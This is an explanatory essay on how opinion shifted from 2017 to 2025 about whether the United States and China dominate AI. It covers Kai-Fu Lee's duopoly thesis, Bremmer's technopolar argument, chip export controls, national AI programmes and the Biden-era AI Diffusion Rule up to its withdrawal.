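# How opinion shifted on whether the United States and China will dominate AI, from 2018 to the 2025 DeepSeek moment

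## 2017–2020: The expectation that the United States and China would share AI between them

Since about 2017, analysts, officials and company leaders have argued over how many countries will lead in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 many of them expected two, the United States and China. From 2021 attention moved to the technology companies, and by 2024 to other countries that wanted their own AI. In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, reopened the argument about who could build the most capable systems.

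The terms unipolar, bipolar and multipolar come from the study of world politics, where a pole is a state powerful enough that others have to plan around it. A unipolar world has one pole with no serious rival, and many scholars describe the United States in the 1990s this way. A bipolar world has two poles. The standard example is the Cold War, when many countries leaned towards either Washington or Moscow. A multipolar world has three or more poles of roughly similar strength. In AI, the terms describe who can build the leading systems and supply them to everyone else. In a bipolar AI world, American and Chinese companies build the systems and other countries choose a supplier. There is no agreed way to measure power in AI. Writers have counted users' data, researchers, start-up money and chips, and the number of poles they find depends a good deal on which of these they count.

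### Kai-Fu Lee's duopoly

Kai-Fu Lee gave the two-country view its name. Lee, a computer scientist, had worked for Apple and Microsoft and run Google's business in China before founding Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm based in Beijing. In September 2018 he published *AI Superpowers*, and in an interview about the book he called the United States and China "the great AI duopoly".

Recent news had prepared readers for this idea. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and more than 280 million people in China watched. Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's wins China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading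 in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), by Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), opened with Putin's line and said the view was common in the world's capitals.

Lee considered deep learning, which trains a many-layered network on a very large number of examples, AI's one great breakthrough, and by 2018 it was about ten years old. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that AI had moved from an era of discovery into one of implementation. Practitioners everywhere knew the algorithms, so in his view success now depended on speed, execution, capital and access to data, and he gave China the edge in all four.

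He accepted that the United States led in science. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the transcript of a lecture in New York, he estimated that it had ten times as many of the very best researchers as China. But he put the number of such researchers at perhaps a thousand, and said China had more of the ordinary engineers who turn known methods into products. He thought a company that wanted better AI should gather more data before hiring "three brilliant scientists".

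Speaking to Nathan Gardels in *The Great AI Duopoly*, Lee compared the two countries' data on three measures. He called them roughly even on breadth, the number of people whose behaviour a company records, because Chinese firms had the bigger home market but the best American ones drew users from all over the world. He gave the Americans a distinct advantage in quality, which is how well a company structures and labels its data. He said China was clearly ahead in depth, which is how much a company knows about each person. People there used their phones to buy groceries, pay utility bills, book trains and take out loans, so their phones recorded a large part of their day.

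Each country therefore led on one measure and they tied on the third, with the case for China resting on depth. Lee's account of breadth varied, however. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that China had three to four times more users and three to four times more depth, and multiplied the two into a tenfold advantage. He told IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than its Chinese rival Tencent, but suggested that data from people who share one language and culture might be worth more. If breadth was even, as he told Gardels, the tenfold advantage shrinks to three- or fourfold, before any discount for quality.

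Lee also predicted how the two countries would divide the world market. He thought American and Chinese apps had grown so different that neither country's companies could break into the other's market, so each side would expand elsewhere. By about 2028, he expected the American zone to cover North America, Australia and Europe, and the Chinese zone to cover Southeast Asia, Africa and part of South America. He said Chinese firms would expand through partnerships with local companies, whereas American firms preferred to own the whole platform. His example fits this contrast poorly, since he said the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing had acquired Uber's competitors in Brazil and Indonesia, which would make it their owner.

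When Gardels asked whether Europe was more or less a technological colony of the Americans, Lee agreed, but added that Britain and France had large aspirations and that European privacy law showed a distinct sensibility. In the book, the prediction is blunter: everybody outside the two superpowers would be "left to pick up the scraps", a line Chandler (2018) quoted in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, written for the business magazine Fortune.

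Lee did not expect this to end in conflict. He told Gardels that an AI arms race would be "a grave mistake". He compared AI to the spread of electricity and thought two separate zones could coexist and learn from each other.

Lee also had a financial stake in the outcome, since Sinovation invested almost exclusively in China and AI was its biggest area. His argument could still be right, but he stood to gain if people believed that Chinese AI companies were about to win. His claims about timing were bold. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, he told an audience at the university's engineering school that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren't Ready for Chinese AI*, he said that China had "more or less caught up" already. The Economist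 put *AI Superpowers* on its list for the year but called it "thought-provoking, if not altogether convincing," in a comment reprinted on the book's website.

### How much of the press described a race

Two studies of news coverage suggest how far this picture had spread, though they measure the language of articles and not what people believed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the first in August 2020. Its researchers searched over 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for what they called the competition frame, which presents AI development as a race between two or more actors, through phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent".

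The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, China's plan or Kai-Fu Lee's book. Most uses of the frame explained the state of the world. In the United States, the people most often linked with using it to press for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) then widened the search to 7.9 million articles that 325 news sources published in the United States between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, but only 3,207 of those, or 2.6 per cent, used any of the four frames the study looked for: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences. In 2020 it occurred 728 times, about as often as the other three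 frames combined, but it still appeared in only 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles.

Those percentages should be read with caution. The competition frame covers rival companies as well as rival states, and the press-release service PR Newswire, which supplied 28 per cent of the AI articles, used it most, with 380 occurrences. The rate for The New York Times works out at roughly 3 per cent. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six that their keyword search had arguably missed. At that rate, the search missed nearly as many framed articles as it found.

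Even if the count were doubled, about 95 per cent of AI coverage would still have used none of the four frames. Much of that coverage was financial reporting, or product news that mentioned AI in passing. The race with China was a regular theme mainly among people who wrote about AI and power.

### The dissenters

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, had tested the idea of Chinese parity six months before Lee's book appeared. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) split AI capability into four drivers and estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver. He averaged the four shares with equal weights to produce an index on which 100 would mean complete control of the technology.

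| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment; start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

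China scored about half as high as the United States and led only on data. Ding called the index a first cut, and some of its measures are rough. It uses the number of phone users as a proxy for data and counts only domestic users, which leaves out American companies' foreign customers. Venture funding also varies a lot from year to year. Lee's book emphasizes China's 48 per cent share of AI venture funding in 2017, but Ding's figures put the share at 11.3 per cent in 2016.

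The two scores also add up to only 50, so half of the capability that Ding measured lay in neither country, which weakens the case for a duopoly. CNAS (2018) published a similar argument in the same month as Lee's book. Beijing and Washington were ahead, it said, but Canada, France and Singapore could also make great strides or build on advances made elsewhere.

Scharre accepted that countries were competing over AI but objected to calling it an arms race. In *Killer Apps*, he argued that the greater danger was not falling behind but that governments that believed in a race would rush to deploy unsafe systems, endangering themselves as much as their opponents.

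Scharre's fuller version, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), adds a test based on the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Wallace's threshold was growth in military spending of more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent. American defence spending on AI research and development was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Doubling it in a single year would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 per cent. Scharre gave no matching figure for China, so the test covers only the United States.

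Scharre did not dispute the pairing of the two countries. He wrote that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, since they had roughly comparable capabilities and each shaped its defence policy around the other. Like Lee, he compared AI to electricity. Both men could reject the idea of an arms race and still see the United States and China as the two leaders in AI.

### Whether data would decide it

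Lee's forecast needed consumer data to outweigh both research and compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Qi Lu, chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu and another executive with a stake in the question, had argued that data was the ultimate driver. Ding calculated that data would have to count for over four times as much as each other driver before China drew level with the United States. His own figures give a multiple of about 5.2, since the two countries tie when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, where *w* is the weight of data and each other driver has a weight of 1.

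A count of phone users doesn't show how much data each one produces, so the true gap may have been smaller. Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans, according to a 2017 report by Lee's firm and the consultancy Eurasia Group that Ding cites. But Lee himself described deep learning as working in one domain at a time. If so, records of payments and takeaway orders would improve lending and delivery, but there was little reason to expect them to help with much else.

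Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that his argument assumed there would be no "deep learning 2.0". He said that assumption "may very well be wrong" and that the United States would probably lead if another breakthrough came. He thought one could come within ten years but would not count on it, because by his count the field had produced only one in sixty-two years. Google researchers had already published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in June 2017. Models of that kind learn mostly from enormous quantities of text, and records of people's grocery shopping add little.

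Lee's expectation that China would do best at implementation has not clearly held up either. Ding's later essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* found that China was poorly placed to spread AI through its economy, citing regulatory obstacles and the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. This weakens Lee's claim but doesn't refute it, because adoption across a whole economy is a harder test than building good consumer apps.

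The expectation of two leaders has lasted better than the reason he gave for it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) still describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race", but attributes the American lead to frontier models (the most capable of their time) and advanced compute. In 2018, Ding had identified hardware as a possible bottleneck for China. In 2015 China had 4 per cent of the world market in semiconductor production, against 50 per cent for the United States, and it relied on foreign companies for graphics processors, the chips best suited to training AI. Four of the top ten American chipmakers specialised in graphics processors, while none of the top ten Chinese chipmakers did.

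## 2021–2023: Technology companies as powers, and an American lead after ChatGPT

Lee and his critics disagreed about how far China had come, but they all focused on countries as the powers in AI. In October 2021 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that a handful of technology companies now also held power that had once belonged only to states. He called the emerging order "technopolar". ChatGPT then made the companies look even more powerful. Over the same period, American limits on chip sales and the weak performance of China's first chatbots persuaded some observers that the United States was the only leading country in AI.

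### Bremmer's technopolar order

Bremmer (2021), in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, summarised his new essay in Foreign Affairs. He argued that oil companies and banks do business inside a government's territory, however badly that government regulates them. The owner of a social network, by contrast, built the space where people meet and still writes its algorithms, holds its data and sets its rules. Bremmer called this sovereignty over digital space. In extracts from the essay in Democracy Digest's *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?*, he added that technology companies also supply more and more of what a modern society needs to function. In China, for example, Alibaba and Tencent dominated payments, social media, online shopping and logistics.

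Bremmer's main evidence was how technology companies responded to the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used. The companies did this on their own initiative, while by his account Congress and the courts failed to act.

AI played little part in any of this. Eurasia Group's *Technopolar World* (2022) listed the trend second among that year's political risks and predicted that "States will fail to halt" it. It emphasized AI far less than the metaverse, an immersive version of the web, and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

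Bremmer sorted companies by how they deal with governments and sketched a future for each type. Globalists, such as Apple, sell everywhere and want light regulation. If they prevailed, the world would avoid a technology cold war, and Europe, which he thought most likely to write sensible rules, would matter more. National champions, such as Microsoft and Huawei, treat their home government as a partner. Their success would bring a technology cold war between the United States and China, and everyone else would have to align with one side. Techno-utopians, a group in which he included the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and, in part, Elon Musk, expect governments to become irrelevant. In their future, central banks would lose importance, and either companies would provide much of what citizens now expect from the state or no one would provide it.

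The cold-war future is close to Lee's duopoly, except that Lee expected the two zones to coexist peacefully. It may also have been nearest to what Bremmer expected. Joel Mathis, in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, took Bremmer's real forecast to be that companies would become "power players" in the US-China rivalry, which is a much smaller claim than the word "technopolar" suggests.

### Force, law and loyalty

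Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, replied in Foreign Policy three weeks later. In the passages reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he pointed out that people in an emergency turn to their government, not the head of Apple. Companies enjoy privileges such as limited liability only because governments grant them. States also control the legitimate use of force, and their citizens will go to war for them. Walt wrote that Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales.

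*“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, written in late 2022 by Daniel Drezner, a professor at Tufts University, added recent examples of governments' power over technology companies. Beijing had kept TikTok's owner from selling the app to an American company. Washington had imposed new chip rules even though they hurt Apple and Intel. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had promised to follow the European Union's new law on online platforms. Drezner also noted that Bremmer himself had written that a split between the United States and China would reward companies that recast themselves as national champions. To Drezner, that sounded like "traditional great power politics playing out in a different venue".

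In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer had already accepted that the companies' servers, money and staff all sit on some state's territory, which gives states leverage over them. He doubted that every government would be able and willing to use that leverage, and Walt's reminder that it exists doesn't resolve that doubt.

*The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) gives a stronger example. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet to Russian-occupied Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval assets. Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Although Ukraine had an army, laws and citizens willing to die for it, it could not carry out the attack without a company's consent. But Ukraine was at war and depended on a foreign supplier, so the case is weaker evidence of what a company could refuse Washington or Beijing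 if either chose to compel it.

His answer is weaker on Huawei and TikTok, where governments decided and the companies had to accept the result. His argument also doesn't address Walt's point about loyalty.

*The Technopolar World* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by eight Columbia University students, distinguished companies that governments fight over, such as TikTok, from companies whose services others use for political ends, as protesters used Facebook in the Arab Spring. Only a company that makes its own choices, as SpaceX did over Crimea, directly supports Bremmer's claim. The students concluded that some companies can act this way "until governments decide otherwise".

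### ChatGPT and the call to bring companies into governance

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bremmer's case had rested mostly on platforms where people talked, shopped and paid. A government might resent Facebook's influence, but it did not need its own social network to be a great power. It seemed more likely to need advanced AI, for its economy and armed forces, and only a few companies had the compute, data and engineers to build it.

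In his 2023 talk *Who runs the world?*, Bremmer again offered his three futures, called all of them "wholly plausible" and said that much now depended on AI. He said companies set the rules in the digital order, but the United States still dominated military security and several powers shared the world economy.

That August he applied the argument to AI in *The AI Power Paradox*, written with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran Inflection AI, another AI company. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that outside China a handful of companies controlled what AI models could do and who could use them, and that these companies alone understood most of what they were building because they guarded their algorithms and computing power.

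Governments were too slow to keep up with AI. The computation used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, while the European Union's AI Act, still a draft, would apply in full only from 2026. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that rules made by states alone would fail. They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, although states would keep a final veto.

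The essay's argument does not justify making companies signatories. If companies know things that governments don't, governments need access to that knowledge, but they can get it through inspections. One of the essay's models is the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system. The essay lists its members as central bankers, finance ministries and regulators, and does not include banks.

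Both men also had an interest in the proposal. Suleyman's company was one of seven that had made voluntary safety pledges that July, and might expect to be included. Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group, sells political advice to businesses. Its *Technopolarity* (2023), published the same month, likewise called for "a formal role in the rule-making process" for major technology companies. Their essay does warn against letting companies capture their regulators.

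Bremmer and Suleyman also did not settle where power lies. They expected private businesses to steer AI for at least the next few years, whatever Brussels or Washington did, yet they called China and the United States "the two players that matter most". They explained China's place by saying that Beijing had absorbed its technology companies into the state. That explanation does not cover the United States, whose government, they said, could not steer its own companies but had kept advanced chips from China. But a government that decides where those chips may go has considerable power over the companies that make and use them.

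Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise another difficulty. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that independent teams had matched OpenAI's GPT-3 within three years, using models less than one-sixtieth its size. They allowed that "a raft of smaller players" might overtake the leading companies, in which case agreements signed by a few large companies would cover less and less of the technology. They proposed an international body that could take dangerous models off the internet, but it would need the kind of government power they thought AI was eroding.

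### From data to chips

On 7 October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced that exporters would need a licence to send China certain high-performance chips or parts for its supercomputers. They would also need one to supply Chinese factories that made processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, where a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip. If a Chinese company owned the factory, officials would refuse the licence by default. The bureau justified the rules mainly by China's military uses of computing and its surveillance of its own citizens, but one official also cited Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

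Lee had based his case for China on consumer data, which its own people produce and no foreign government can withhold. Advanced chips, however, came from a few foreign suppliers over whom Washington had influence. American policy came to depend on "using chips as a chokepoint", in the words of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That gave observers of the policy reason to judge a country's position by its access to compute.

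By that measure China looked weak. Toner, Xiao and Ding's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* argued in June 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". They found 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips. They wrote that much Chinese work reproduced or adjusted research published abroad, so a slowdown elsewhere would probably slow China too, and compared China to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. Censorship added to the difficulty, because companies had to answer for every politically sensitive reply, which made it risky to offer a chatbot that would write about anything.

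They also examined two celebrated Chinese systems. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users reported that it made mistakes in basic mathematics.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weaker than the evidence for dependence. The essay's estimate of two or three years, perhaps more, came from unnamed Chinese researchers. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month, Ding gave a measured figure, that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. Because GPT-3 dated from 2020, this does not show how far they were behind the best model of 2023. Ding had reviewed 26 Chinese models and found none trained with the human feedback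 that OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into something closer to ChatGPT. His review stopped at 2022, and he said he might have missed some.

The three wanted to show that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might let "China or somebody else" move ahead. Altman had a clear commercial interest in the question. Helen Toner, who worked at CSET, also sat on OpenAI's board, but her argument went against Altman's warning. *Regulate or Compete?* likewise judged the American lead large enough to permit safeguards.

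Ding had already told Fortune in July 2019 that people exaggerated China's abilities, as Vanian (2019) reported in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*. The new evidence, which came from language models, supported the view that the United States led and that China followed and depended on it.

Toner, Xiao and Ding had conceded that China "may yet turn a corner". By May 2025 Bremmer was citing DeepSeek's models and a Huawei chip cluster as proof that China remained "highly competitive". Ding's remark in the interview that open-source methods "aren't available to Chinese companies right now" is now especially out of date, since DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download.

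### Two poles again

In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer conceded that none of his three futures had quite arrived. He now described a world with two poles. In the United States, technology companies increasingly shaped national policy, while in China the state had taken full control of such companies. He expected most advanced economies to align with the United States and much of the developing world to prefer what China offered. Lee had predicted a similar division in 2018, but he based his prediction on competition between apps.

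The part of this revision about China agrees with much of what Drezner and Walt had argued. It is also hard to reconcile with the warning in Eurasia Group's 2022 forecast that clamping down too hard on companies such as Alibaba would keep China from building the digital infrastructure it needed.

The American half of Bremmer's argument relied heavily on Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 election and then received wide authority over the federal workforce. Bremmer acknowledged that the alliance might fray and that Trump's policies on trade, immigration and science often went against what technology leaders wanted. Musk left the government at the end of that month. Bremmer's more durable point is that AI, unlike earlier internet platforms, needs government support to grow, which ties companies and states together but leaves unclear which is in charge.

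Export controls and bans on foreign platforms can therefore support either side. Drezner saw them as proof that states were in control, while Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, saw them as a response to companies' power over chips, compute and models. The two readings are compatible, since a government may act because companies have become powerful and still get its way.

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations called the AI world "bipolar" in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), but wrote that private laboratories increasingly rival states within it. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thought companies could cut weaker countries off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or regulation.

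His figures suggest that the two poles are unequal. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. In computing power, the world was "bipolar" in the sense that China was well ahead of everyone else, but the United States had about five times as much as China.

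Segal's main example of friction between companies and the state is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in what Segal saw as an apparent attempt to punish it, even while the company's model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. The military evidently needed Anthropic's product but could also damage its business, and in June 2026 a US order cut foreign access to AI models. Segal concluded that it was still an open question whether companies or the state should govern AI. Bremmer (2026) similarly complained that August, in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, that almost nobody was governing it. But in November his own programme introduced the subject as a contest between the United States and China, in GZERO Media's *The high stakes of the global AI race* (2026).

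## 2024–2025: National AI programmes and the fight over American chip exports

Until 2024, most governments featured in this debate only as customers of American or Chinese companies. That year, many started paying for their own data centres and language models under the name "sovereign AI". Nearly all of them needed American chips to do it, and in January 2025 the US government tried to decide how many each country could have.

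### What a country can own

The term has no settled meaning. CNAS (2024) traced it to digital sovereignty, the older idea that a country should control the digital technology that shapes its economy, defence and politics. Governments have since aimed for very different degrees of control.

The most common project is computing infrastructure, such as a domestic data centre. This keeps data inside the country, though the machines usually run on foreign chips. A government can also take a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local text so that it handles the national language better. Training a new model from scratch costs far more but removes the need for a foreign developer. Almost no country can also make its own chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says it is hard to envision any such computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

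CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed AI projects by June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Of these, 59 per cent built infrastructure and 32 per cent built or adapted models. The projects span 67 countries, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. That total includes both money already spent and planned spending that may never happen.

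About 40 per cent of the model projects train their models from scratch. All of the resulting models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A weaker model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

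### Nvidia's sales pitch

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was one of the main promoters of sovereign AI. In November 2023 he told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). He repeated the message on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, in a conversation with the UAE's minister for AI.

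Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog. He argued that a country's data holds its culture, history and common sense, so the country should refine that data itself (Zawya, *Create your own sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia's Jensen Huang tells WGS Dubai*). "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024).

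Countries with national AI programmes would still rely on others to make the chips. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called Huang's later complaint that Britain lacked its own AI infrastructure "somewhat self-serving", since Britain would certainly build it largely from Nvidia's products. Nvidia also had reason to seek new buyers because the big American cloud companies were designing their own chips. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

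Huang's financial interest in the sales doesn't make him wrong, but his cultural argument supports training models on local data better than it supports buying a data centre, because a country can train models on rented machines. A later version of NVIDIA's blog post is titled "Every Country Needs AI" and replaces "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country".

### Abu Dhabi and South Korea

In 2023 the US government began requiring a licence for sales of advanced chips to the UAE, which had close ties with China. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, negotiated for months and gained access to Nvidia chips in return for giving up its investments in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner.

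Abu Dhabi's government has since launched a sovereign AI cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion. CNAS lists more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in it. That works out to nearly $900,000 per chip, so most of the budget must cover other things. Sensitive data stays in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates the service, on infrastructure from G42's group.

South Korea put more of its effort into building a model. With government funding, a group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly in Korean and English. The main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which SK Telecom obtained itself. The company released the model in December 2025 for anyone to download and use commercially.

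The Korean model A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 and its contemporaries took around 10²⁵, so A.X K1 used perhaps a fifth as much computation as leading models had two or three years earlier. Training methods had improved since then, so the gap in ability may be smaller than the gap in computation.

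South Korea now has a model that no foreign company can withdraw and engineers who know how to build another, while Abu Dhabi has a service it was able to set up quickly. Both depend on Nvidia for chips, but the US rule of January 2025 would have treated them very differently.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The G42 deal persuaded American officials that they could use access to chips in negotiations, but that negotiating country by country was too slow. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, announced a worldwide system for controlling chip exports.

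According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), exporters would need permission to send advanced AI chips to almost any country. They would also need it to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models that had taken 10²⁶ or more operations to train. No existing model met that threshold, and open-weight models were exempt. The rule then relaxed these requirements by country:

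- Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips freely. They were Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal, as before. So could Macau.
- Everyone else went into a middle group with limits. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Poland and the Baltic states.

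For the middle group, officials would normally approve sales until a country used up its quota, and then refuse them. Some purchases did not count toward the quota. The table combines figures from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It gives the limits in H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time.

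| Buyer | Limit | Counted towards the quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 | No |
| All other buyers in the country, to the end of 2027 | About 50,000, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington | Yes |
| An approved local company | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | No |
| An approved company based in the United States or a top-group country | 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power in any one middle-group country | No |

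For example, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives Poland's quota as 790 million points of processing performance, the unit used in the rule. Each H100 counted for about 15,830 points, so Polish buyers could have bought roughly 49,900 of them for about $1.25 billion. That is twice as many chips as OpenAI needed for GPT-4, and the H100 is better than the chips OpenAI used. The quota could instead have covered about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer and faster GB300s.

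An agreement between Warsaw and Washington would have raised Poland's limit to about 26,400 chips, and one approved Polish company could have imported another 84,400 by the end of 2027. A university could have imported 1,500 chips without a licence. France added about that many to its Jean Zay supercomputer in 2024, for some $44 million, according to CNAS (2024).

The quotas limited computing power, so they covered fewer chips of each new generation, but 13,200 GB300s would have done as much work as 49,900 H100s. CSIS's description of the quotas as shrinking is therefore a little misleading. Poland would still have fallen behind countries without a quota, because the performance of AI chips was doubling about every 1.9 years.

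### The arguments for and against

The Biden administration introduced the rule because it worried that Chinese organisations could get round the existing controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, or by buying them through shell companies in countries that could still import them. It also worried that the Gulf states, with plenty of energy and money, might attract the data centres in which American companies trained their best models. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep that infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries.

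They also thought buyers had no alternative to American chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) reported the administration's view that China couldn't export many AI chips while it was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. One forecast was that China would make 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million chips at home, and that the American companies' chips would be more powerful. If that was right, Washington could ask for a lot in return for access.

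Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, praised this approach in The Wall Street Journal. His company competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips. Nvidia and Oracle, which stood to lose sales, lobbied hard against it. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably more than the 7 per cent limit allowed. It called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea".

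The companies' best argument was that the rule would give most of the world a reason to buy from China. This argument was weak in the short term, and even CSIS, a critic of the rule, accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon. Harithas was more concerned that, over many years, the richer countries in the middle group might build a modest alternative of their own, using simpler chips and open-weight models, many of them Chinese. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model a week after the rule was announced.

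By mid-2026 CNAS had found that national AI projects in six countries, including the UAE, Singapore and Egypt, used Chinese models or technical help. The US government never enforced the quotas on chip exports, so they can't have been the cause. The finding suggests that China offered these countries models well before it offered them chips.

The complaint that the rule insulted allies was stronger. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were outside the top group, including Poland and the Baltic states, which were among Washington's most loyal supporters. So were 17 of the European Union's 27 members, which Rhodium Group said would fracture the EU's internal market. Defenders of the rule replied that few of these countries had plans large enough for the limits to matter. CSIS thought this missed the point, because forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it would never win.

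### The withdrawal and the Gulf deals

Harithas thought President Trump would probably keep and expand the rule. Instead, on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Biden had made diffusion "a bad word".

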